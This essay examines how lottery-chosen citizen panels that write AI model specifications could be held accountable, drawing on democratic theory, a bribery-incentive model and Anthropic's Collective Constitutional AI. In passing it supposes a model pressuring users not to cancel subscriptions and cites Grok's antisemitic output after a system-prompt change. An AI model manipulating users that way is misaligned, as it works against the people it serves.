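# How Citizen Panels Chosen by Lot Could Be Held Accountable for the Values They Set for AI

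## Panels chosen by lot, AI values and the meaning of accountability

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery so that together they resemble the population, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and issue recommendations or decisions. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lottery, or sortition, and many courts still choose jurors that way. Governments have revived the practice over the past few decades. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, lists 733 cases from 34 countries between 1979 and 2023 in *Innovative public participation*. These groups are also called citizens' juries, panels or councils, depending on their size and the country, and this section uses "panel" for all of them.

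A panel chosen by lot could also settle some of an AI model's values. A company that trains a model has to decide how the model should behave when people disagree about what good behaviour is, and a panel could write or approve the principles for those cases in the company's place. Several AI companies have tried some form of public input (Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023, is an early case), and proposals made in 2026 go further. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, called for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be separate from AI companies and national governments. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposed a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, serving for two years, who would choose three sets of principles for AI models. A company that adopted none of the three would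 lose access to federal contracts.

All these schemes face the same objection. The people who have to live with a panel's decisions did not choose its members and cannot vote them out as they could a politician, because the members go home when the work is over and never stand for re-election. The political theorist Vandamme, in *Citizens' assemblies and accountability* (2023), calls this the main theoretical objection to assemblies with real power. Theorists dispute whether elections are the only remedy, but the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what a panel does, what it would write for an AI company, and what "accountable" means.

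### From invitation to report

A panel begins with a commissioner, usually a government, that wants an answer and has the power to act on it. The commissioner sets the remit, which is the question and the limits on the answer. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who compared panels from many countries for the OECD in 2020, recommend a remit broad enough to leave many answers open and narrow enough to keep the group on the subject. They also relay a warning that commissioners should not steer members towards an answer they have already picked. Organisers, ideally independent of the commissioner, then recruit the members, choose the experts and moderate the discussion.

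Recruitment usually takes two lotteries. Organisers first invite people at random, often 10,000 to 30,000 according to *Assembling an Assembly Guide* by DemocracyNext (DemNext), a non-profit that promotes assemblies. They then draw again from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in gender, age, geography and socio-economic position. The adjustment can correct only for those traits, so the panel may still be unrepresentative in its attitudes to AI. People who agree to spend several weekends discussing AI may well be keener on it, or more afraid of it, than those who decline.

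The members learn before they decide. In 79% of the processes that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė examined, experts came to present and answer questions. Members could ask for information and invite speakers in only 35%. This matters for accountability because otherwise the organisers control what the panel knows. The members then discuss the question, look for common ground and agree on recommendations. The average process took 3.7 full days of meetings, spread over six or seven weeks. Preparation takes longer than the meetings. DemNext's *Before the Assembly* allows at least two months for securing the commissioner's commitment and designing the process, and up to two more for the lottery.

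In the vast majority of the OECD cases, the panel's final report was advisory, so the authority owed the members a response and reasons but could reject recommendations. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data on what happened next for 55 cases. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of them and none in 11%. These figures are encouraging, but the cases with follow-up records probably had better results than the rest, and Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė want more data before drawing a firm conclusion.

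Snohomish County, in Washington State, recently asked 40 randomly selected residents how its local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they met over three weekends, put in more than 1,000 hours in total and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Their advice concerned one county's offices, whereas a panel that wrote principles for a widely used model would be deciding for people far beyond any one county, most of whom would never hear of the panel.

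### What a model specification is, and who writes it

AI companies write model specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave, and then train the models towards them. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Anthropic uses its constitution to explain to its model, Claude, the situation Claude is in and the reasons behind what the company wants. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the constitution is a crucial part of training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, although Claude may not always live up to it.

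OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which developers and users cannot override (no help with making a bomb, for instance), from defaults, which they can change. The Model Spec's revision of 29 October 2026 groups the guidance around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Few people would object to any of the five, but people disagree about what to do when two of them conflict, for instance when respecting a user's agency means letting that user come to harm.

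Employees write both Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads the team shaping Claude's character, is the constitution's primary author, according to Valentine's (2026) interview, *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* Another Anthropic employee, Carlsmith (2026), mentions having helped to write it in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*. More people are involved at OpenAI, where anyone on staff can comment or propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final updates. In Newsroom America's account of the October revision, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the model within them.

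Frazier objects that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or its equivalents at other companies. That description seems right. OpenAI does collect public feedback and reports that it led to many changes, but the company itself decides which feedback to act on.

### A panel on persuasion

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his heart medicine because of a video he saw. A woman says she is about to send her savings to someone she met online last month. Another user is leaning towards a political party, and the model could probably talk her out of it. In which of these conversations should the model try to change the person's mind? Engineers can measure how persuasive a model is, but their training gives them no special standing to say when it should persuade.

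Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) use rules on AI persuasion as their running example in *Democratic AI is Possible*. They also imagine an assembly of 100 UK citizens who spend 60 hours, over six full days and four evenings, advising the government on the risks. Suppose instead that an AI developer asks 100 people chosen by lot to write the rules on when its model may try to change a user's mind. They hear from psychologists, consumer groups and the company's own engineers, then adopt a short set of rules by 71 votes to 29. The model may argue against a plan that puts someone's life or savings at risk, but it must be open about doing so. On party politics, it must set out the arguments without trying to persuade the user, unless the user asks it to take a side.

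The members would also have to decide whether each rule is a hard rule or a default that users can change. For example, they would decide whether the man with the heart condition may tell the model to drop the subject. The company may then train the model on the members' text, train it on an edited version, or not use the text.

### What accountability means

People use the word "accountability" loosely, often as a compliment. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), likened it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed defining it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever can demand an answer, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or sometimes a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

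To be accountable, the persuasion panel would have to explain its decisions, such as why its members treated a user's savings like a user's life but treated party politics differently. Somebody would need a real chance to question that explanation and judge the answers, and consequences would have to be possible. A report on a website supplies only the explanation. Bovens says explicitly that transparency falls short of accountability, because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise it.

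Scholars have argued about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. He deliberately uses "consequences" in a broad sense that covers fines, resignations and vetoes, as well as the discomfort of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. An ombudsman who cannot punish anybody can still hold others to account if a parliament can act on the findings.

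That leaves room for what theorists call discursive accountability, in which people give and challenge reasons but face no formal penalty. Vandamme points out that a social sanction remains, because people who ignore what others expect of them can face public disapproval or shaming. It is unclear how much that would matter to 100 private individuals whose names hardly anybody knows.

The philosopher Goodin (2003) writes in *Democratic Accountability* that accountability is always *of* some agent, *to* some other agent, *for* some state of affairs. The claim "The panel will be accountable" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't say to whom or for what. Goodin also distinguishes between the actions, results and intentions that people may have to answer for. The members of the persuasion panel can reasonably answer for their actions (did they stay within the remit and listen to the evidence?)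 and their intentions (was anyone there to do an employer a favour?). It is harder to hold them accountable for results, because the text passes through the company's training before it reaches users.

Accountability is also distinct from authorization, which is the right to decide in the first place. Vandamme notes that an assembly can acquire that right indirectly, from elected politicians who set it up or from a referendum approving the use of assemblies for certain purposes. The persuasion panel has neither, because its mandate comes from a company, which can give it only because it owns the model. The panel therefore has a weaker right to decide than a government's assembly has, and explaining its rules well afterwards would not strengthen that right.

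Responsiveness is also different from accountability. A body is responsive when its decisions follow what people want, and a panel might manage that simply by resembling the population, without answering to anyone. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, whom Vandamme discusses, thinks responsiveness is the more important of the two. A panel might also go against majority opinion, say to protect a minority of vulnerable users, and defend the choice well under hard questioning, which would make it accountable but unresponsive on that point. Bovens treats consultation as an input to a decision, whereas accountability in the narrow sense comes after the decision, so a company that surveys a million users before convening its panel has not yet made anybody answerable.

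### Who answers for what

Several parties make the persuasion rules, and Goodin's blanks (who is accountable, to whom and for what) need to be filled in separately for each. The panel is accountable to the wider public, meaning everyone it decides on behalf of who was not chosen in the lottery, for the rules it wrote and its reasons for them.

The organisers are accountable to both the members and the public for the process. Vandamme observes that organisers, rather than members, often claim that an assembly represents the population, and that organisers also make the key design choices. If they invite only speakers who think persuasion by chatbots is harmless, and the panel then sets a lopsided rule, the organisers are mostly responsible for it.

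The commissioning company is accountable for what it does with the panel's rules. It can adopt them, reword them, drop the awkward ones or train the model carelessly. It also influences the result beforehand by setting the remit. For example, the question "How should our model persuade people responsibly?" assumes that the model may persuade people. The company owes an account of its decisions to the public and to the 100 people who gave it 60 hours of their time.

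Failing to separate these duties leads to what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which a policy passes through so many people that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Suppose that a year later a newspaper catches the model pressing users not to cancel their subscriptions. The panel's members reply that their rules never allowed it. The organisers reply that subscriptions were outside the remit and so never came up. The company replies that the model generalised from its training in an unexpected way, and OpenAI does list unintended generalisation among the reasons its models depart from its Spec. All of them may be telling the truth, and the matter will go no further unless a forum is entitled to question each one about its own part.

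### How much power the panel has

How much each of them has to answer for depends on how much power the company has given away. Ovadya and colleagues grade this on a scale of democracy levels from L0 to L5, taking inspiration from the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. Applied to the persuasion rules, the scale looks like this:

| Level | What the company gives away | What happens to the persuasion rules |
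|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company's staff write them. |
| L1 | A hearing | The panel makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it sees fit. |
| L2 | The drafting | The panel writes finished rules. They take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance. |
| L3 | The decision | The panel's rules bind the company. Only a pre-arranged procedure that finds a rule infeasible can stop it. |
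| L4 | The starting signal | The company commits in advance to convening a binding panel whenever a set condition arises, such as the launch of a new model. |
| L5 | The arrangements themselves | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when panels meet and how they work. |

The experiments that AI companies have run so far rank low on this scale. Ovadya and colleagues put both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums, in which representative groups discuss AI policy, at L1. Their example of L4 is Meta's Oversight Board, a body of appointed experts whose rulings on individual posts bind the company (its broader policy advice does not, and counts as L1). Nobody designed the Board to represent the public, however, so the scale measures how much power has moved but not whether the right people received it. Frazier's council would probably come near L4 for the government's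 own purchases, since new members would take up the question every two years, but a company that didn't care about federal contracts could stay at L0.

Moving up the scale changes who is accountable for the decision. At L1 the panel gives advice and the company decides, so a critic of the persuasion rules can go to the company. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė make the same point about governments, where decision-makers accept accountability for what they do with a panel's advice. Vandamme agrees that the panel's lack of accountability matters less when accountable decision-makers surround it, or when its output goes to a parliament or a referendum for approval. At L3 those safeguards are gone. The company can truthfully say that it has no choice, and the only people who could explain the rule are 100 citizens who have gone back to their jobs. Errors also become harder to undo, and Ovadya and colleagues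 warn that moving to a higher level with a deficient process can mean being bound by a poorly made decision.

For that reason they pair the levels with 13 dimensions of quality, including representation, deliberation and accountability. Under accountability, they ask whether the lines of oversight are well understood, whether sufficiently powerful organisations are holding the authorities to the level of democracy they promised, and whether those authorities and the democratic system respond. In their imagined UK assembly, an independent body reports on how far the government has carried out the recommendations. The body has few formal powers, but its public profile gets it answers.

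Nearly all of this concerns the organisers and the commissioner. The framework places the panel's own duty to give reasons under a separate dimension, legibility, which concerns whether outsiders can find, understand and verify the reasons behind a decision. This is transparency in Bovens's sense. A company could do well on both dimensions even if the people who wrote its persuasion rules never had to answer questions from anyone outside the panel.

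## Whether people who cannot be voted out can be accountable

Elections let voters see how politicians' decisions turn out and remove those who have served them badly. Most politicians want to keep their seats, so they act with the next election in mind. Panel members don't face re-election, so the objection is that nothing makes them serve the people they decide for.

Landa and Pevnick (2020) argue in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* that repeated elections do two things. They let voters replace a representative with a better one, and the prospect of being replaced gives the representative a reason to act in voters' interests. Voters can remove even an honest, hard-working politician because they disagree with her. A fine for corruption might supply some of the incentive that a panel lacks, but it would not let the public remove a panel member over a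 disagreement.

### Deferring to strangers

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that the public loses control over decisions when panels chosen by lot make them. *A militant defence of democracy* (Lafont 2020) argues that elected institutions rely on accountability, while institutions filled by lot rely on deference, because panel members speak only for themselves and may change their minds however they like. Lafont calls this deference blind. According to her *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have reached themselves, had they thought about it with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows nothing about economics and picks a party that shares her priorities does not. Lafont doesn't think consent solves the problem,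 because people who freely hand every decision to a dictator are not governing themselves, even if they keep the right to take the power back.

We can't count on panel members to decide as we would just because they are ordinary people like us. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, accepts that ordinary people probably have fewer hidden agendas than politicians and lobbyists, but they can't share everyone's values, because the public disagrees about values. Somebody who trusts Oxfam on poverty relief cannot also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite, and a representative panel will contain people from both camps. The 29 members who voted against the persuasion panel's rules heard the same witnesses as the 71 who voted for them, so a user who wasn't there cannot know in advance which side she would have joined. If she reads the panel's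 reasons and agrees with them, she is trusting her own judgement rather than the panel's.

Panel members are meant to learn things and change their minds as they deliberate, and the more they do so, the less they resemble the people they came from. Lafont warns that members could become "the ultimate usurpers" if others treat their voice as the people's. That seems a real danger with an AI company, which would have strong reason to announce that the public wrote its rules.

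People seem to care whether panel members resemble them. In a survey by Pow, van Dijk and Marien, which Lafont discusses, respondents were more willing to accept a panel's outcome if they saw its members as similar to themselves, whether or not they liked the outcome. They also wanted members to resemble them on the trait relevant to the question, and wanted the opposing side to be included. Lafont rightly replies that public attitudes cannot settle whether deferring to a panel is legitimate, but a panel that people refuse to accept will not last long.

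She objects to panels that bind everyone while bypassing the citizenry, but she welcomes panels that inform public debate. A vote by the wider public on the panel's rules would also address much of her objection. She is comparing panels with democratic government, where citizens have some control to lose. By contrast, the public does not elect the employees who write a model specification, and users already defer to them almost blindly, though they can switch to a rival's model if they happen to know how its rules differ. The panel takes no vote away from these users, but it could still leave them worse off if politicians who would otherwise have regulated persuasive chatbots decided that the public had already settled the matter.

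### Having no part in it

If a panel always reached the decision you would have reached, Lafont's worry about mismatched values would fade, but you would still have had no part in the decision. Abizadeh (2020), in *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition*, describes elections as a mechanism for people's political agency as well as for accountability. Vandamme credits him with the objection that panels with the final say harm the agency of everyone not selected. Alexander Guerrero's book *Lottocracy* proposes replacing an elected legislature with twenty bodies of 450 people each, chosen by lot. According to a review in Boston Review, this would leave roughly 99.997% of citizens without direct influence over policy. A panel of 100 setting an AI's values for a hundred million users would include only one user in a million.

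This does not lead Abizadeh to reject lotteries. He thinks elections conflict with equality and impartiality and don't make governments responsive enough. As a compromise, he proposes a parliament with one elected chamber, to preserve people's agency, and one chosen by lot, to give them equality. A panel convened by a company has no elected chamber alongside it.

Vandamme himself has some sympathy for the objection. In a blog discussion he started, *On the legitimacy of citizen assemblies*, he wrote that he found it hard to imagine accepting the verdict of representatives over whom he had no control, and wondered whether he thought so because he grew up in an electoral democracy. Another participant asked why he then accepted the verdicts of trial juries. He answered that a jury's decision does not apply to the whole population and that jurors have no interests at stake in it. Neither reason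 holds for the persuasion panel, because its rules apply to every user and some of its members will be users.

### What a vote is worth

The political scientists Landa and Pevnick worry that panel members may misuse their power. They assume that people respond to incentives and that at least some will use public office for private gain. One voter among millions hardly affects an election, but one member of a panel of 100 may well tip a decision, an influence they call pivotality. In an elected legislature, pivotality is useful because it gives representatives a reason to study the issues, and the wish for re-election directs their efforts towards what constituents want. Pivotality without accountability is "outright dangerous", they write, and they cite evidence from Feddersen and colleagues that it makes people's decisions more self-interested.

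The danger they describe in most detail is the prospect of a future job, which can influence people without an explicit bribe. If a wealthy trade group is known for giving well-paid jobs to former legislators, current ones can infer that helping the group may get them hired. Elected politicians can go only so far in pleasing the group because they will need the voters again. People chosen by lot know they will soon leave office however they perform, so doing the group a favour may be their best chance to benefit from having been chosen. Members of the persuasion panel might notice, for example, that an advertising firm had hired three people from an earlier panel who had voted for loose rules.

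Landa and Pevnick accept that a sense of civic duty would restrain some members, but each member also knows that her own honesty will not sustain the general norm and could cost her a lot of money. Having members who resemble the population doesn't help enough either. A representative majority will probably refuse rules that most people would detest, but members can still vote themselves generous pay and do favours for a narrow interest.

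All this is theoretical, as Landa and Pevnick acknowledge, because no country is run by lottery and there is nothing to measure. Their main target is also a system that replaces elections altogether. They acknowledge that organised lobbying has not emerged around British Columbia's citizens' assembly on electoral reform, or around deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people who have discussed an issue. They attribute this to deliberative polls having no authority and electoral reform having no obvious winners and losers. This explanation is plausible but convenient, since it lets them set aside the good behaviour of existing panels. Rules on persuasion do have obvious winners and losers, including advertisers, political parties and the commissioning company, so the persuasion panel would be a harder test than British Columbia's assembly.

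They conclude that people should consider a panel's findings but have no duty to defer to them. The more influence a panel has, the more reason others have to corrupt it. An AI company that wants to give a panel real power can't easily avoid this problem, because the panels safest from bribery are those the company can ignore.

### How well elections discipline politicians

Defenders of panels often reply that elections don't make representatives accountable either. Vandamme reports that Przeworski, Stokes and Manin called governments accountable if citizens can tell which ones represent them and can keep or remove them accordingly, and that they argued these conditions often aren't met. In *Democracy for Realists*, Achen and Bartels found that voters know little about what their representatives do and are bad at working out who is to blame for hard times. Voters may therefore punish a government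 for a drought or a flood, or judge its whole term by the economy in the last few months. Even a well-informed voter has only one vote to judge dozens of decisions made over several years.

The most famous finding in this literature, Achen and Bartels's report that voters punished incumbents for shark attacks, may also be the weakest. Landa and Pevnick cite later studies, including one by Fowler and Hall, that raise serious doubts about the evidence on sharks and natural disasters. They also cite research on electorates as a whole, which finds that politicians answer to voters to a substantial degree even though individual voters know little. One reason may be that judging results takes less knowledge than judging policies. For example, a voter can notice that she has lost her job without understanding interest rates.

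Fear of voters can also make policy worse. Lafont discusses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a country's mild sentences work well until an offender spared prison commits a horrific crime. An opposition politician can then win votes by demanding harsher sentences, even if they would increase crime. Pettit would hand sentencing policy to a commission that included a cross-section of the public. Lafont replies that a public which hasn't learned why mild sentences work could still be swayed by the next such campaign, whoever sits on the commission.

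This evidence helps the case for panels less than their supporters might hope. As Vandamme says, a deficient check still has some use. Even Achen and Bartels accept that politicians who want re-election will try not to get caught breaking ethical norms that everybody shares. Elections therefore seem better at deterring flagrant misconduct than at steering particular policies. A politician would probably not lose a seat over whether a chatbot may argue with a man about his heart medicine. If a panel decided a question that small, the public would give up little practical control, but it would still lose the protection that elections give against bribery.

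### Equality, responsiveness and trust

According to Vandamme's summary, Landemore, who proposed the citizens' assembly on frontier AI, sees accountability as part of good governance and thinks a regime can be democratic without it. On this view, democrats should first find institutions that include people and treat them as equals, and then make those institutions accountable. She may be right about what "democratic" means, but a badly governed panel is still a problem, so her argument only postpones the question of whether its members can be held accountable.

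The equal chance of selection is also incomplete. As the Boston Review essay points out, somebody living off a trust fund can agree to serve for years far more easily than somebody who runs a small shop or looks after a grandparent. Having the panel meet for only a few weekends reduces this problem because it takes much less time. But a draw among UK residents gives users of the same model in Kenya or Brazil no chance of selection, so its equal odds cannot reassure them.

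Guerrero, who puts responsiveness first, argues that voters know too little to monitor politicians, so rich and organised interests capture those politicians, whereas people chosen by lot need no donors and have time to learn. But it is hard to say what a panel should respond to. If its members follow public opinion as it stands, a poll would be cheaper. If they follow what the public would think after 60 hours of evidence, outsiders can't easily tell whether they have succeeded, because the public has not heard that evidence. The Boston Review essay also objects that, because Guerrero thinks most people's views on policy reflect ignorance or manipulation, a panel that worked as he hopes would listen to what people said about their lives but discount what they wanted done. It adds that the experts who teach the members could be captured, and that his safeguards against lucrative jobs after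 office might protect elected politicians just as well. Responsiveness may well be what matters, but someone still has to question the panel to find out whether it is responsive.

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge offers the reply that best fits the panels that exist today. She distinguishes sanction-based accountability, for people who would misbehave without the threat of sanctions, from trust-based accountability, for people who already want to do what is expected of them. Vandamme illustrates the first with a government minister, whose power brings a risk of corruption, and the second with a researcher, for whom a regular report may be enough, without the threat of dismissal. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge applies the idea to politicians who would pursue their constituents' aims even without sanctions. She adds that the two motives are always mixed,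 and in another essay she recommends mechanisms outside elections as a supplement to control by threat, so she is not proposing to run a powerful institution on trust alone.

There is some evidence that panel members deserve trust. Lafont grants that members of actual panels tend to behave responsibly and feel accountable to their fellow citizens. Vandamme expects them to feel accountable to one another too, since a selfish proposal has to survive discussion by the whole group. But Mansbridge's politicians earn trust because voters chose them for their aims, whereas a lottery picks a cross-section of the public regardless of aims, including the usual share of opportunists. The good behaviour Lafont mentions also comes mostly from panels that only gave advice, and Lafont, Landa and Pevnick all expect behaviour to get worse once members have real power to sell. Trust therefore looks adequate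 for a panel that advises a company but doubtful for one whose decisions bind it.

### The price of a bribe

Some simple arithmetic shows what a panel would need in place of elections. The model below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a member can gain *g* by breaking the rules, for instance by selling her vote. She does so when

*g* > *q*(*V* + *S*) + *c*

where *q* is the chance that somebody detects it, *V* is what keeping her office is worth to her, *S* is the total of all other penalties (fines, lost work, disgrace) and *c* is the cost to her conscience, which she pays whether or not anyone finds out. For a panel member *V* is zero. The table shows how people in different positions respond to a bribe of 100, with all sums in thousands of pounds.

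| Who is offered the bribe | *q* | *V* | *S* | *c* | *q*(*V* + *S*) + *c* | Response to a bribe of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected politician | 0.2 | 400 | 50 | 20 | 110 | Refuses |
| Panel member, same conditions | 0.2 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 | Accepts |
| Panel member, certain detection | 1.0 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 70 | Accepts |
| Panel member, much heavier penalties | 0.2 | 0 | 450 | 20 | 110 | Refuses |
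| Panel member, better detection and heavier penalties | 0.5 | 0 | 180 | 20 | 110 | Refuses |

With these numbers, openness alone is not enough, because the penalty is so small that the member would still profit even if every bribe came to light. If only the penalty were raised, it would have to be at least eight times as heavy, or £400,000 (the table's £450,000 brings her total level with the politician's). Raising both works with a detection rate of one half and a penalty of £180,000, which is severe but imaginable.

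The politician's honesty also depends on the table's assumption that she always loses her seat if caught. If voters forgave half of the politicians caught, *V* would in effect fall to 200, the total would drop to 70, and she would take the money. A politician who isn't standing again has a *V* of zero, just like a panel member, although her party may still monitor her. The need to win elections can also raise *g*, because politicians, unlike panel members, have campaigns to pay for.

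Detection of corruption may be hard to improve. Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, sees promise in lotteries but criticizes most proposals because they give the people selected the open-ended task of making laws. Writing principles for an AI model is also open-ended. If a member votes for looser rules on advertising because she hopes for a job, camera footage of the meeting will not distinguish her from a member who believes in looser rules. Investigators could learn more by checking her bank account and who employs her next.

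Heavier penalties also burden honest people. Landa and Pevnick warn that the threat of punishment would deter many people from serving, and that those who still accepted would differ from the rest in ways that adjusting for age or income cannot correct, such as being keener on risk or fame. Suppose that investigators wrongly find one in 50 honest members guilty. A penalty of £180,000 then costs each honest member £3,600 on average, or £60 for each of the 60 hours she gives to the persuasion panel. With the £450,000 penalty, it would be £150 an hour. Forcing people to serve would prevent refusals, but Landa and Pevnick think it would restrict individual freedom too much and compare it to *The Hunger Games*.

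Reducing *g* may be easier. If members could not work for the commissioning company or its rivals for some years afterwards, and this reduced the bribe's value to them to only 25, the panel member in the table's second row would refuse it even if detection and penalties stayed the same. Landa and Pevnick call it naive to expect such rules to close off every subtle way of rewarding a favour, but they are thinking of whole legislatures. It would be much easier to keep track of 100 people who made one set of rules.

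### Honest mistakes and honest disagreement

The inequality is about members who knowingly do wrong. Vandamme lists other reasons, unrelated to bribery, why a panel might depart from public opinion. Its members may have learned facts that most people don't know or come to see the merit of a minority's view, as a panel is meant to help them do. Or the organisers may have biased the process.

Suppose the persuasion panel's rule on health turns out badly. The model argues with people who have stopped taking their medicine, and some of them stop telling it anything about their health. The panel's members gained nothing from the rule, and all of them believed it would save lives. Heavier penalties for bad results would not have made them wiser, but might have made them timid or inclined to write whatever the people judging them wanted to hear. The panel would then have lost the independence that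 made it worth convening.

Disagreement about values is even further from misconduct. One user thinks adults have the right to ruin themselves, and that a model should state its concern once and then drop the subject. The 71 members who voted for the rule disagreed, and an investigator could read all their emails and find nothing improper. On a panel about AI values, complaints like this user's are likely to be far more common than bribery, because decent people disagree about the questions the panel exists to settle.

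Under an elected government, she could at least vote for somebody who shared her view, even if one vote makes little difference. No value of *q* or *S* gives her an equivalent. She needs a way to dispute the panel's reasons and get the rule changed, perhaps through a wider vote or a later panel. Before she can use it, she has to know whether the answer she objects to came from the panel's rule or from something the company did in training.

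## How a panel's decision becomes model behaviour

If the user who thinks adults have the right to ruin themselves tells a chatbot about a risky plan and it argues with her for ten minutes, she can't tell from the conversation why it did so. The cause may be the rule that 71 panel members voted for, a company lawyer's rewording of that rule, an engineer's guide to grading the model's answers, or a recent update that had nothing to do with the panel.

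### From the question to the running model

There are seven stages between the company's question and the model's answer, and people can change the result at each one. For the persuasion panel they look like this:

| Stage | Who can change the result | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The company, which sets the remit, and the organisers, who choose experts and examples | Drafts of the remit and the briefing material |
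| Panel text | The members, and the organisers who help them draft | Successive drafts and the votes on them |
| Editing into a specification | The company's writers | The panel's text beside the published one, with a reason for each change |
| Training | Engineers, people paid to rate answers, and AI models that do the same job | A description of the training data and a log of changed settings |
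| Testing | Whoever writes the test conversations and the marking guide | The tests, the guide and the failed answers |
| Release | Company managers, and developers who build products on the model | Results for the released version, and its system prompt |
| Later updates | The company | Dated versions of the specification, and the same tests run on every new model |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives at the start of a conversation. A company can edit it without retraining the model, so a careless edit can quickly undo a panel's work. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post by Chan for the research group GovAI, gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to its system prompt.

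The specification is the easiest part to follow. OpenAI keeps a public archive of the Model Spec's released versions going back to February 2025, so anyone can compare them. Training is much harder to inspect, and Chan accepts that companies may consider the details of their training data too commercially sensitive to publish. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps a little. It requires companies to submit their specifications to the AI Office, and Chan thinks it may also require them to document how well a model follows the parts of its specification that bear on a systemic risk, such as harmful manipulation. Rules on persuasion could well be among those parts, but the documentation would go to a regulator, not to the panel or the public.

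Chan also warns that a developer might respond to public input by changing its specification but not the model's behaviour. That would be an easy way to ignore a panel, because the members would see their words in the specification and have little reason to suspect they had been ignored.

### What 1,002 Americans were asked

The best-documented attempt to carry public views through to a trained model is still Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in detail. Anthropic's 2023 blog post of the same name lists the judgement calls behind it with unusual candour.

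A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. They had to have read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because people without that background had submitted confused or off-topic statements during the pilots. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, the participants heard no experts and never discussed anything with one another. They used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.

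The team started the voting with 21 statements of its own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues seem too quick to conclude that these made little difference to the outcome. They reason that only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them, but several of the seven ended up in the public's principles almost word for word, including one against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Anthropic's first example of how the public's principles resembled the company's is a principle about human rights that the team had supplied as a starting statement. The public did not come up with that principle, though its votes for it still matter.

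### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance. It removed those that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was a fair judgement about a chatbot in 2023, but it would be wrong about a model that can send email, so even a technical exclusion needs a recorded date and reason.

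The team then had to choose among the 275. Polis had sorted the voters into two opinion groups according to how they voted, and the team ranked each statement *s* by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

Each term is the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees with the statement. Multiplying the terms lowers the score of a statement that one group dislikes, however popular it is with the other. A statement scores 0.475 if 95% of group A and 50% of group B agree with it, and 0.7225 if 85% of each group agree.

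Even that second statement would have narrowly missed the cutoff of 0.723. How much agreement a public statement needed depended on the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, not on a theory of consent. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and went down the public's ranking until it had 95 as well, partly to make the two texts comparable and partly because it worried that training might fail on a text of a very different length.

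The persuasion panel's rules, which passed by 71 votes to 29, would have failed this test. A group-aware score cannot exceed support in the less enthusiastic group, which is never higher than overall support, so the rules would have scored at most 0.71 however the groups were drawn. The statements that dropped out in 2023 included one putting the common good above individual rights and another putting individual liberty above collective welfare. A filter like this protects minorities and produces a text that few people will hate, but it removes the disputes on which a company most needs outside help. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between the surviving principles to the model.

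Three people then merged overlapping statements, first working separately and then settling their differences by consensus. For example, they combined three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into one. Anthropic was not sure that removing duplicates was right, since keeping them would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion. The paper includes a table of the mergers so that readers can check them, but the row on diversity mistakenly repeats two statements about asking users for clarification. Readers therefore have to go back to the raw data to find which statements lay behind the principle on accepting all kinds of people. Even in open research, a trivial mistake like this can easily make a principle harder to trace.

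Finally, the team reworded all the statements to suit the training method, which needs instructions for choosing between two answers. Participants had submitted statements that AI should never control humans or try to lead them. The version used in training was "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." The team was trying to change as little as possible, but the new wording turned a ban into a ranking, so if both answers break the ban, training still rewards the milder one.

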